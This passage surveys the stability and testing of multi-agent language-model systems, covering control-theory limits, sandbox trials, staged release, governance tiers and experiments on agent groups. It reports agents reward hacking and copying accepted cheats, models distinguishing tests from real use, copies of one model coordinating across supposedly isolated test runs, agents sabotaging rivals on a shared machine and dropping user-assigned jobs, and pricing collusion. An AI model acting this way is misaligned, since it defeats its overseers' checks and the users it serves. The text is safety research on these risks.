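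*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys attempts to put language models in charge of machines and networks. Usually, the model chooses targets or limits every few seconds or minutes, and a faster conventional controller with proven stability carries them out. If the controller tolerates disturbances and the model's errors are bounded, the system stays within a distance of its target that depends on the size of the errors. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because nobody can yet reliably supply the bound. A model can be confident and wrong, so its stated probabilities don't reveal its error rate, and exact methods for verifying neural networks don't scale to language models.

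Even with a bound, the template would only partly address the worry about coupled agents, because it treats the model's error as an external disturbance. In a coupled deployment, the error may depend on other agents' recent actions. If it does, it is part of the feedback loop, and the analysis must include a gain for it. Du and Chan report that work on groups almost never certifies their collective stability. Nagaraj's certificates for groups of generative models do cover collective stability, but only for an assumed rate of self-correction.

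Testing can put a statistical bound on how often an agent overreacts. If testers nudge an agent 3,000 times and its response never exceeds the limit, they can be 95% confident that under those conditions it exceeds the limit less than once in a thousand times. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day might still exceed it about ten times a day. The system may still be stable, since a loop that usually halves a disturbance but multiplies it by 20 on one pass in a hundred still shrinks it on average. But the average is reassuring only if the overreactions are independent, and copies of one model may all overreact to the same message. The nudges also have to resemble the messages the agent will receive from other agents, and the testers may never have seen those messages.

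A more promising method is to put the limit outside the model. Suppose that ordinary software sits between each shop's agent and its price list, and lets the price differ from 20 dollars by at most 0.8 times as much as the rival's price does. The loop gain is then at most 0.64, whatever price the model proposes. Two drone-swarm systems that Du and Chan describe, SwarmGPT and SkySim, already do something comparable. A language model proposes where the drones should fly, and a separate filter corrects the plan to prevent collisions. Du and Chan consider this the only design for groups that offers a real safety guarantee today, although the guarantee covers collisions and gives little assurance about other kinds of group misbehavior.

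An external limit of this kind also still holds after a model update, because it doesn't depend on the model. The developer would have to measure an agent's gain again for each new version and, strictly, whenever the agent gets new instructions or tools or adds to its memory. The weak point of the external limit is the 20-dollar figure. Somebody has to reset it when costs change, and if they base the new figure on the rival's prices, they recreate the feedback loop that sent the two Amazon sellers' prices into the millions.

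Somebody has to enforce the rule about connections. A grid operator can refuse to connect a converter, and a company that runs all its own agents can limit which of them exchange messages and how often. A marketplace could require sellers' software to keep its price responses within a limit, but it can't see the agents that buy from a competitor's site and resell on the marketplace's site. The open internet has no equivalent of a grid operator that can refuse connections.

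Unlike converters, language-model agents also rearrange their own connections. In some designs that Du and Chan cover, the model itself sets how strongly the agents influence one another, or which agents communicate. An agent that starts three subagents has changed the network on which its certificate depended. Each subagent could pass its test and the group could still exceed the limit, unless the software that launches subagents makes them share their parent's allowance of responsiveness.

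## The case for testing whole deployments directly

An operator can also skip the analysis of single agents and test the group by running it. The operator builds a copy of the deployment with the same agents, instructions, tools and connections, replaces the customers and the bank with stand-ins, and runs it long enough for the agents to respond to one another's responses. If nothing goes wrong, the operator releases the real system to a small share of users, watches for trouble and increases the share in steps.

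*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises operators to "test the system, not its components". It recommends starting in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) with few agents and few permitted actions, and adding more as the operator gains confidence in the safeguards. It also advises testers to cause faults on purpose, for example by taking a subagent offline or making two tools contradict each other, and to record whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it.

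### What a trial of the whole group can find

A tester who runs the whole group doesn't need a Jacobian or a way to measure how much one message differs from another. The agents can come from different companies, and those companies don't have to reveal how their agents work, because the tester only has to run them.

A trial can also reveal failures that have nothing to do with instability. The cartel in Anthropic's pricing game could have passed a linear stability analysis, but comparing its prices with the wholesale cost could have revealed the problem. Reid and colleagues also describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which four agents spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. Someone modeling that group with equations would probably not have included a variable for whether the agents believed the list existed.

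*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that collusion and cascading failures "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations", which is too strong as a general rule. Researchers used tests of single cars under cruise control to predict fairly accurately how much a line of them would magnify a slowdown. But they knew which quantity to measure and how the cars would influence one another, and people who deploy language-model agents often know neither.

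Testers who run a whole deployment still need to know what to look for. In the hypothetical example of two coding teams that share a notes file, testers who tracked only the total number of skipped tests would record a pass even though the failure occurred during the trial.

### What the guidance of 2026 asks for

Principle 6 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, on multi-agent stability, makes deployers responsible for testing for behaviour that emerges from interaction, and developers responsible for working out beforehand how errors could spread. Developers should consider errors that build up over time, affect many agents through a shared component or feed back on themselves. Another principle calls for criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing a system, and a staged release needs such criteria.

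*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, suggests that deployers could pilot AI systems in sandboxes before releasing them more widely. It presents this as an option because it makes no policy recommendations. The review also found little evidence from deployed systems about failures that spread between agents, and no standard way to test how reliable agents are.

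Neither Principle 6 nor Bengio and colleagues' section on groups of agents specifies a quantity to measure or a pass mark. Reid and colleagues come closest to doing so. They suggest tracking what happens to an injected fault, how many agents switch supplier at once, and whether the prices of supposedly independent sellers move together. But they set no thresholds, and they deliberately leave the choice of safeguards to each organisation because the stakes differ so widely.

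None of this is binding, because the Singapore Consensus is an agreement among experts and the Australian report includes a disclaimer that it does not commit the government to anything. A company could run three agents together for an afternoon, see no problem and truthfully say that it had tested for emergent behaviour.

It seems natural to pass a deployment that contains a fault and fail one that amplifies it, since the distinction resembles a loop gain below or above one, but the result depends on how long the testers watch. A small excess of X in one of Turing's isolated cells grows before it fades, so a tester who stopped too early would wrongly fail a stable cell. It is easier to wrongly pass an unstable system, because early growth can be small. The gap between the two coding teams grows by only 22% in the first week, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

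### What a trial can miss

The result of a trial at one size and layout may not hold at another. Turing's fully linked cells, for example, are unstable in a group of eight but stable in a group of nine. Starting small and adding agents, as Reid and colleagues recommend, limits the damage if something goes wrong early, but success with 20 agents is not strong evidence about how 2,000 will behave.

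Rare conditions are another problem. Suppose a deployment fails at random about once a year. The chance of a failure during a 30-day trial is only 8%. To be 95% confident that failures come less often than once a year, the operator would need three years without one. Running 36 copies for a month each would provide three years of operation, but this would help only if the test simulated whatever causes the failure, such as a bank outage or a panic among customers.

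Testers can create some rare conditions by injecting faults. If a deployment has 30 places where a fault could enter and testers try six kinds of fault at each, they have 180 cases to run. If the dangerous failure needs two faults at once, they have 16,110 pairs to run. The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so each case needs repeating, and running every pair ten times would take 161,100 runs of the whole group. Reid and colleagues warn that the amount of computing required can become prohibitive, and that existing methods therefore use simplified simulations, which leave a wide gap between what developers test and what happens after release.

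A group of agents might also behave well in a trial because its members recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now tell tests apart from real use more often. Making a test more convincing requires more realistic connections to the outside world, but these can break the test's isolation. For example, copies of Mythos 5 in supposedly separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories.

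### Releasing in stages

Staged release avoids the problem of realism because the later tests take place in the real deployment. But the strength of the coupling may grow with the number of agents, so the early stages can be the least informative. Suppose that agents share an online service and send more requests when it is slow. If everyone used these agents, each extra request would trigger two more, a loop gain of 2. If the gain is proportional to the share of users who have the agents, an operator who doubles that share at each stage would see the following:

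| Share of users with agents | Loop gain | Total requests resulting from 100 extra ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 125 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 167 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 500 |
| 80% | 1.6 | grows until the service fails |

An operator who only waited for breakdowns would see three successful stages and then a collapse. If the operator instead sent 100 extra requests at each stage and counted what followed, there would be a clear warning at 40%. Causing a small disturbance and measuring the response is therefore much more useful than just watching for trouble.

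Returning to an earlier stage may not undo the damage. In Nakao and Mikhailov's networks of predators and prey, a pattern that appeared at the instability threshold persisted well below it. Agents also take actions that their operator can't reverse alone, such as buying goods or sending data to another company.

Some safeguards can cause instability. Reid and colleagues imagine a market in which shopping agents all rush to a seller that has cut its price slightly. The seller raises its price in response, the agents rush to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, which would give people and other agents more time to respond. But delay can also make strongly linked agents overshoot, as in the two-shop example, so anyone who plans to impose a delay should include it in the trial.

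### Who holds which information

How much of a deployment anyone can test depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Example | Who could test the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | A company's own agents for processing insurance claims | The company |
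| Federated governance: several organisations accept shared rules | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | The participants together, or the marketplace |
| Open environments: no central authority | Personal agents that deal with strangers' agents on the web | Nobody |

A company can leave the first tier unintentionally. If it builds a customer-service system for people and a customer sends an agent instead, the group now includes an agent that the company never tested and doesn't control.

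The developer of a model knows how it trained and tested the model, and can compare one version with the next. It generally doesn't know which instructions, tools and neighbours each customer's agents will have. The deployer knows these things about its own agents and keeps their logs, but it can see only the outward behaviour of other companies' agents. A marketplace operator can see everybody's prices and the order in which they changed, so it can notice when prices move together. It usually can't see why an agent changed its price or what the same agent is doing on another site. A regulator starts with less information than any of them, though it may have the power to demand it from all of them.

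Two multipliers were enough to predict the runaway prices of the two Amazon sellers. Each owner could look up one multiplier but had no reason to know the other. Amazon listed both prices, yet it was Eisen, an outsider with no access to either program, who worked out the multipliers from those listings.

In the second tier, the shared rules can require joint trials. Reid and colleagues propose a common sandbox where participants enter their agents and all see the results. Hammond and colleagues point out that commercial secrecy can hinder such tests. A host that runs the agents without inspecting their internals would partly address this concern.

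Without a joint trial, a company has to build stand-ins for the other agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that these could be copies of its own agents, though they acknowledge that this is less valid. The Amazon case shows that such a test can mislead. Two copies of profnath's program would have lowered their prices by about 0.3% per round, and two copies of bordeebook's would have raised theirs by 61%. The real pair raised theirs by 27%, so a test with copies would have led profnath's owner to expect a slow fall in prices and miss the rapid rise.

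### Agents without common governance

Open environments are the hardest case for every method. A linear stability analysis requires knowing how each agent responds to the others, but agents in an open environment join and leave without notice. Someone would have to enforce any limits on how strongly each agent may respond. A trial of the whole group requires the other agents to take part, and a hostile agent could behave well until the trial ended.

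Even counting the participants is difficult. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. Many accounts that look like independent agents may be programs run by a few people.

Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of rivals. Six months later, it may face dozens of agents that compete for the same scarce slots and have adapted their strategies. The agent's own release helps cause this change, so its developer can't avoid the problem by collecting better data beforehand.

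Staged release loses much of its value because each company controls only its own stages. If eight companies each supply agents to a different 10% of the shared service's users, then 80% of the users have agents and the loop gain is 1.6, even though each company could report that it had stopped at the safest stage. One operator also could not stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, since Reid and colleagues found no arrangement for halting agents across all of them at once.

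A company can still treat unknown agents as untrusted and cap how fast its own agents act and how much they consume, as Reid and colleagues recommend. In the shared-service example, a cap on requests would limit how much each company's agents add to the overload. The service could still fail if enough companies connected agents, even if every agent stayed within its cap, and no company would know how many others had connected theirs.

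## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

Researchers have run many small trials with groups of AI agents, and some of these trials compared the group with a single agent on the same task. The groups often did worse, but that doesn't show that they were unstable. A group can fail because a small disturbance grows, but also because agents copy each other's bad behaviour, have conflicting instructions, or settle into a stable but harmful state.

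### Teams that divide up a task

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents giving business advice scored 2.92 points lower than single agents on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. When some team members refused, the others stopped emailing them and continued with the willing agents, so the final proposal was less likely to reflect the objections.

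Several of the same researchers then looked for causes and remedies in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They ran five Claude models alone and in teams of one project manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs 4,000 dollars and discharging one costs 500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most 1,000 dollars per patient. No program can do both on the test data, where catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least 1,445 dollars per patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

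The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the other two. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. More capable models therefore don't reliably have smaller or larger gaps, and a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

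Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to leave a problem to others who are present. It is unrelated to Turing's diffusion. Each coder worked on its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data or to fix it when they saw that it was missing cases.

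To check this explanation, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. When they controlled for these three behaviours, a single agent's advantage over a team shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. The marking model had access to each run's final score, which could have biased it, although it had to support every mark with a quotation. The explanation fits the news task less well, holding consistently only for Opus 4.7.

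Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's files. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, but in the news task it left teams of Opus 4.6 agents 8 points behind.

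These results are best described as a stable but harmful outcome. The coders in the basic team could not message one another, and the program could be unsafe without any small error growing. A tester might reproduce the problem with one agent by assigning it an eighth of the program and seeing whether it checks the rest. The study included only Claude models, so other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

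### A cheat that other agents copy

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on *reward hacking*, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and forbade them to write code that merely fitted the tests. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone.

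Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that shared a record of each member's latest code, labelled to show whether the check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but only 68% if the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

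Part of the apparent group effect came from the instructions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not receive it.

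Most of these experiments showed an agent a record that Vaid had prepared in advance, so testers could repeat them with one agent at a time. Such tests would be more informative than the usual per-agent evaluations and would distinguish between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), ideas and goals that agents persuade one another to adopt likewise failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

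### How many new cheats one cheat causes

The spread of a cheat through a large group depends on both how many agents see it and how often they copy it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a number from epidemiology, the average number of new cases that one case causes in an otherwise unaffected population. If each affected agent passes a bad strategy to $d$ others before someone corrects it, and each recipient adopts the strategy with probability $q$, the number is $dq$. Like a loop gain, it has to exceed one for a small outbreak to grow. If 44% of the agents that see a cheat copy it, but each cheat reaches only two agents, $dq$ is 0.88 and the cheat will die out.

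With several kinds of agent, the reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of a table showing how many new cases each case in one kind causes in each kind, including its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that each case among company A's agents causes 0.5 new cases at A and 2 at company B, while each case at B causes 0.5 at B and 0.3 at A. Each company alone would contain an outbreak, but together their reproduction number is $0.5+\sqrt{2\times0.3}$, or about 1.27, so an outbreak can grow. Wu and colleagues warn that the number depends on the deployment and can't be read directly from tests of a single handoff.

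Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 always submitted honest code, and the other 191 could do either. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

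On average, about 4.5 of a cheater's six neighbours were free to copy it. If a cheating neighbour makes each of them 42 percentage points more likely to cheat, one cheat causes about 1.9 new ones per round. This estimate is probably too high, because some agents had several cheating neighbours and the calculation credits each of those neighbours with the full effect.

The rise from 11% to 30% is a factor of 1.4 per round, but some of the agents that cheated weren't copying anyone. In the first round after the planted cheat, about 21 of the free agents (11%) cheated, and at most six of them could have seen it. At least 15, or about 8% of the free agents, must have had another reason. (The figure of 2% is presumably lower because it averages over more rounds and networks.) These agents may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated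 after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

If 8% of agents cheat in every round for reasons other than copying, each cheat has to lead to only about 0.9 more through copying to produce the same rise. At that rate, a single cheat would lead to about ten in total before the copying died out. The estimates therefore range from 0.9 to 1.9, and the experiment doesn't settle whether one cheat could keep spreading through copying alone. On the second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

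Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured such a number and tested predictions based on it in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models on a flawed check until the models learned to exploit it, then placed one at the start of a chain of agents. Each later agent saw $k$ pieces of accepted code that the agent before it had written for other tasks.

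Let $\theta$ be the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat, and $u$ the probability that it gets code accepted without cheating when it sees none. If a small fraction $x$ of the accepted code consists of cheats, an agent sees one with a probability of about $kx$. It then produces cheats at a rate of about $k\theta x$, alongside other accepted code at a rate of about $u$. The fraction of cheats that the next agent sees is therefore

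$$x_{\text{next}} \approx R\,x, \qquad R = \frac{k\theta}{u}.$$

In effect, this is a linear stability analysis of a chain without cheats, with steps along the chain in place of steps in time. Agents that solve more tasks honestly have a larger $u$, so their honest code dilutes the cheats.

Hu and colleagues estimated $R$ for two Gemini models, each on a full set of tasks and on a harder set, with agents shown five pieces of code. Agents that saw only honest code did not cheat. In three of the four combinations of model and task set, $R$ was below one and cheats became rarer along the chain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder set, $R$ was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) and cheats became more common.

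$R$ was that high only for cheats with comments that justified them. For cheats without such comments, $R$ was below one even on the hard tasks. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain, so a tester who had measured only cheats without them would probably have predicted, wrongly, that cheating would die out.

The researchers also calculated that, to stop the spread on the hard tasks, they would have to mix in enough honest solutions to make up about 53% of the candidates. Cheats multiplied when no honest solutions were added, persisted at 36% and declined at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence that measuring individual agents' responses can predict whether a behaviour will spread through a group, though the cheats used in that measurement came from an earlier run of the same kind of chain.

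### Orders that swing more at each step

The growth of a small disturbance is easier to measure in a supply chain, because the agents' decisions are numbers. If each company overreacts slightly to its customer's orders, small changes in consumer demand can become large swings in orders at the factory. This is called the *bullwhip effect*, and human managers produce it too.

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, had four agents each run one company in a simulated chain for 12 periods. The table gives the variance of each company's orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand, averaged over three games without disruptions:

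| Who places the orders | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that passes orders on unchanged | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Textbook restocking rule | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

Amar did not test any agent alone, but the retailer is close to a single-agent baseline because its customers don't react to it. All three models already overreacted in that role. The variance roughly doubled at each further step in the DeepSeek chain but hardly changed in the Luna chain. The textbook rule also amplified the swings, so the effect isn't unique to language models.

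The models often ordered nothing for a while and then bought a large batch. A linear analysis describes this poorly, because a small fall in stock leads either to no order or to a whole batch.

When Amar reran the games with the same customer demand, the supplier's figure in one Luna game changed from 8.0 to 134.2. Both runs of that game included a fire at the supplier. Amar concludes that the chain amplifies small differences between early decisions. New randomness in later decisions could also have contributed. The differences between models are uncertain because there were only three games per condition.

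Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, found a similar pattern in the Beer Game, a classroom supply-chain exercise with four companies. In the best configuration, AI agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams. But runs with identical customer demand diverged. The differences were larger further up the chain and grew over time, as early orders changed the stocks and backlogs that later decisions had to deal with. Limits on the agents' orders reduced the extreme swings, as did further training that rewarded the whole chain's performance.

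Random errors can accumulate for a while even in a stable system before levelling off, so divergence between runs doesn't prove that a chain is unstable. To tell the difference, researchers could change one early order by a few units and compare the average of many runs with and without the change. Still, the growth from company to company resembles the line of cars under cruise control, where each car magnified the slowdown of the one in front.

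### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic gave three copies of a model contradictory jobs. Each had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. Agents of every model soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another more and more aggressively.

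Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then backed down. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up the jobs their users had assigned them.

Anthropic doesn't report a single-agent baseline, but an agent on its own would have had no other agents to fight. The underlying cause is that the agents' goals conflict. The program can end up in only one language, so at least two of the three instructions must fail even if the agents don't fight.

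The escalation might also be a runaway loop, in which each hostile act provokes a stronger one. A researcher could test this by measuring how strongly each agent retaliates against a provocation of a given size and checking whether the loop gain exceeds one. The truces suggest that some models either retaliate less or change how they respond once they understand why the others are interfering.

### Groups that settle on a bad outcome

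The price matching in Anthropic's pricing game is probably one example. A single-agent test can't reveal it, because a lone seller has no one to collude with. The agents were following their instructions, which were to maximise their own profits.

Anthropic compared groups with single agents more directly on decisions between two options, such as which candidate to hire. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Anthropic then divided the facts among four agents so that the facts they all had favoured the wrong option and only individual agents knew the decisive ones. In 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Human groups also tend to settle on what everyone already knows, while private facts go unmentioned or fail to change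 the consensus. Once a group has agreed on the wrong answer in this way, more stability makes the problem worse.

Agents in a group can also interfere with one another without any runaway loop. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that reached the finished code fell steeply as the groups grew. More agents editing the same files will produce more clashes even if none reacts to another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents largely avoided clashes by staying out of one another's files, which reduces the coupling between them. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still merged most of its changes.

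### What a stability analysis could have predicted

| Result | Classification | Could a stability analysis have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Teams write less safe programs | Stable but harmful | No |
| Agents copy cheats | Spread by imitation | Yes, given the copying rates and the number of contacts |
| Orders swing more along a supply chain | Growth of a small disturbance | Partly, if agents respond gradually |
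| Agents fight over a shared machine | Goal conflict | Perhaps the escalation, but not the conflict |
| Sellers match prices | Stable but harmful | Only that the prices would last |
| Groups choose the wrong option | Stable but harmful | Only that the consensus would last |
| Large groups fail to merge their work | Stable but harmful | No |
| Agents flood a job queue | Unclear | Only if delays cause extra requests |

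Even where the answer is yes, someone has to know which behaviour to measure. Hu and colleagues could calculate a threshold because they already knew which cheats they were looking for. Anyone who knew both Amazon sellers' multipliers could likewise have predicted their runaway prices. Experiments in which agents agree on names allow a fuller analysis because the possible choices are fixed in advance.

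None of these experiments shows Turing's mechanism. A Turing instability at first leaves the average unchanged, but in Vaid's networks the average share of cheaters nearly tripled. Agents with an empty record almost never cheated, so the increase must have come from what agents saw of their neighbours. Diffusive exchange can't raise the average, because it pulls cheaters towards honesty as strongly as it pulls honest agents towards cheating.

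In Vaid's networks, as in the hypothetical coding teams with a common notes file, cheating encourages more cheating and warnings restrain it. Unlike in those teams, cheating did not trigger the warnings, because the planted honest agents warned about the faulty test whether or not anyone nearby had cheated. An experimenter could add that link by having agents post warnings only when they see cheating, and then vary how far the warnings travel. If local warnings kept cheating low everywhere, but sending the same warnings to the whole network made cheating rise in some neighbourhoods and fall in others, that would be evidence for Turing's mechanism.

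## A linear stability analysis of language-model populations, and what it misses

Calculating whether a group of agents is stable requires knowing how each agent responds to every situation it can meet. Nobody can list those situations for an agent that trades or writes code. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two words, a task small enough that every situation can be listed. They could therefore do a linear stability analysis using the measured behaviour of four models.

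### The naming game

The task comes from the *naming game*, which researchers use to study how conventions emerge. A program repeatedly draws two agents at random from a group, and each agent chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its own and its partners' choices from its last five rounds. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group.

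Flint and colleagues used eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "her" and "his", and four models: GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. Every agent in a group ran on the same model.

Groups of 24 often reached a different outcome from the one their agents' first choices suggested. With both Llama and GPT-4o, agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" even more often. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African", and agents that leaned towards "straight" formed groups that favoured "gay". In the 2026 journal version, Flint and colleagues add that classic naming-game models, whose agents follow simple rules, produce only the first effect. They call all three effects "collective misalignment". The term here refers to a mismatch between individual and group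 preferences, because neither word in a pair is the safe choice.

Group size also mattered, as Llama groups switched to "gay" only when they had at least six agents. Larger groups were generally more predictable, and above a certain size every group that reached consensus chose the same word. That size ranged from two to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

### From a model to an equation

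Each remembered round has four possible outcomes, because two players each chose one of two words. With a memory of $H$ rounds, the number of possible memories, including the empty one, is

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^H = \frac{4^{H+1}-1}{3},$$

which is 1,365 for $H=5$. Flint and colleagues described each of these memories to the model in a prompt and read off the probability that it would choose each word. A language model calculates such probabilities before it writes anything, so they didn't have to ask the same question many times. The resulting table covers everything an agent can do in the game, and simulations can use it in place of the model.

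They checked this shortcut in two ways. For Phi-4 with a three-round memory, they compared the table with 1,000 ordinary answers for each of 64 memories. Four of the 64 differed at the 5% significance level, where chance alone would produce about three. They also ran groups of live agents for three combinations of model and words. The results closely matched the simulations, although each point used only 50 live runs, or 20 for Llama.

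Now let $x_k$ be the share of agents whose memory is in state $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting an agent in state $j$. In a very large group,

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k.$$

The sum counts agents that arrive in state $k$, and the last term counts agents that leave it, since every round changes an agent's memory. One unit of time is one round per agent on average. If all the agents remember only "her" and an agent with that memory always chooses "her" again, nothing changes, so consensus on either word is a steady state.

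Call the consensus state $n$. The Jacobian there has the entries

$$J_{ij} = -\delta_{ij} + P_i(j,n) + P_i(n,j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities describe what happens when a deviating agent in state $j$ meets an agent in consensus. The deviating agent may end up in state $i$, or it may push its partner into state $i$. Because the shares add up to one, Flint and colleagues drop the consensus state itself, which leaves a table with 1,364 rows and columns. Its largest eigenvalue determines whether a few deviating agents fade away or multiply.

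### The calculation with a one-round memory

A shorter memory makes the calculation easy to do by hand. Suppose that almost everyone chooses the usual word. Let $a$ be the share of agents that chose the odd word in their last round, and $b$ the share whose partner did. An agent repeats its own odd word with probability $r$ and picks up a partner's with probability $s$. (The numbers used here are invented.) Each use of the odd word leaves a trace in two memories, so

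$$\frac{da}{dt} = -a + (ra+sb), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -b + (ra+sb).$$

The eigenvalues are −1 and $r+s-1$, so consensus is unstable if $r+s$ exceeds one.

Testing one agent alone means giving it partners that always choose the usual word. The agent can repeat its own odd word but never copy one from a partner, so the eigenvalue is $r-1$. With $r=s=0.6$, the agent alone is stable, with an eigenvalue of −0.4, but the group is unstable, with an eigenvalue of +0.2, as in the example of the two shops.

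With a five-round memory, each trace lasts for five rounds and an agent can hold several at once, so the calculation needs the full table. A lone agent still always settles, provided every memory leaves it some chance of choosing its partner's word. So if a group of agents running a real model has a positive eigenvalue at consensus, it is an example of the general claim.

### What the eigenvalues showed

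Llama provides such an example. For the words "less" and "more", its eigenvalues are +0.207 at one consensus and +0.169 at the other. A small deviation from consensus on "less" doubles after about 3.3 rounds per agent, and large groups never settled on either word. This disagreement is harmless, but unlike the Amazon sellers' programs, Llama is a language model whose behavior was measured, and it reaches a steady state when tested alone.

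Most combinations gave a different result:

| Model | Both consensuses stable | Only one stable | Neither stable | An eigenvalue of practically zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

(One published eigenvalue, −8.50 for QwQ-32B at "old", must be a misprint, because the largest eigenvalue of this Jacobian can't be below −1. The table counts it as stable.)

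In 32 of the 44 combinations, both words are stable, so the signs of the eigenvalues can't determine which word a group will choose. Their sizes don't determine it either. For GPT-4o, the eigenvalue is −0.766 at "her" and −0.615 at "his", so a group recovers faster from a small deviation at "her", but GPT-4o groups tend to choose "his".

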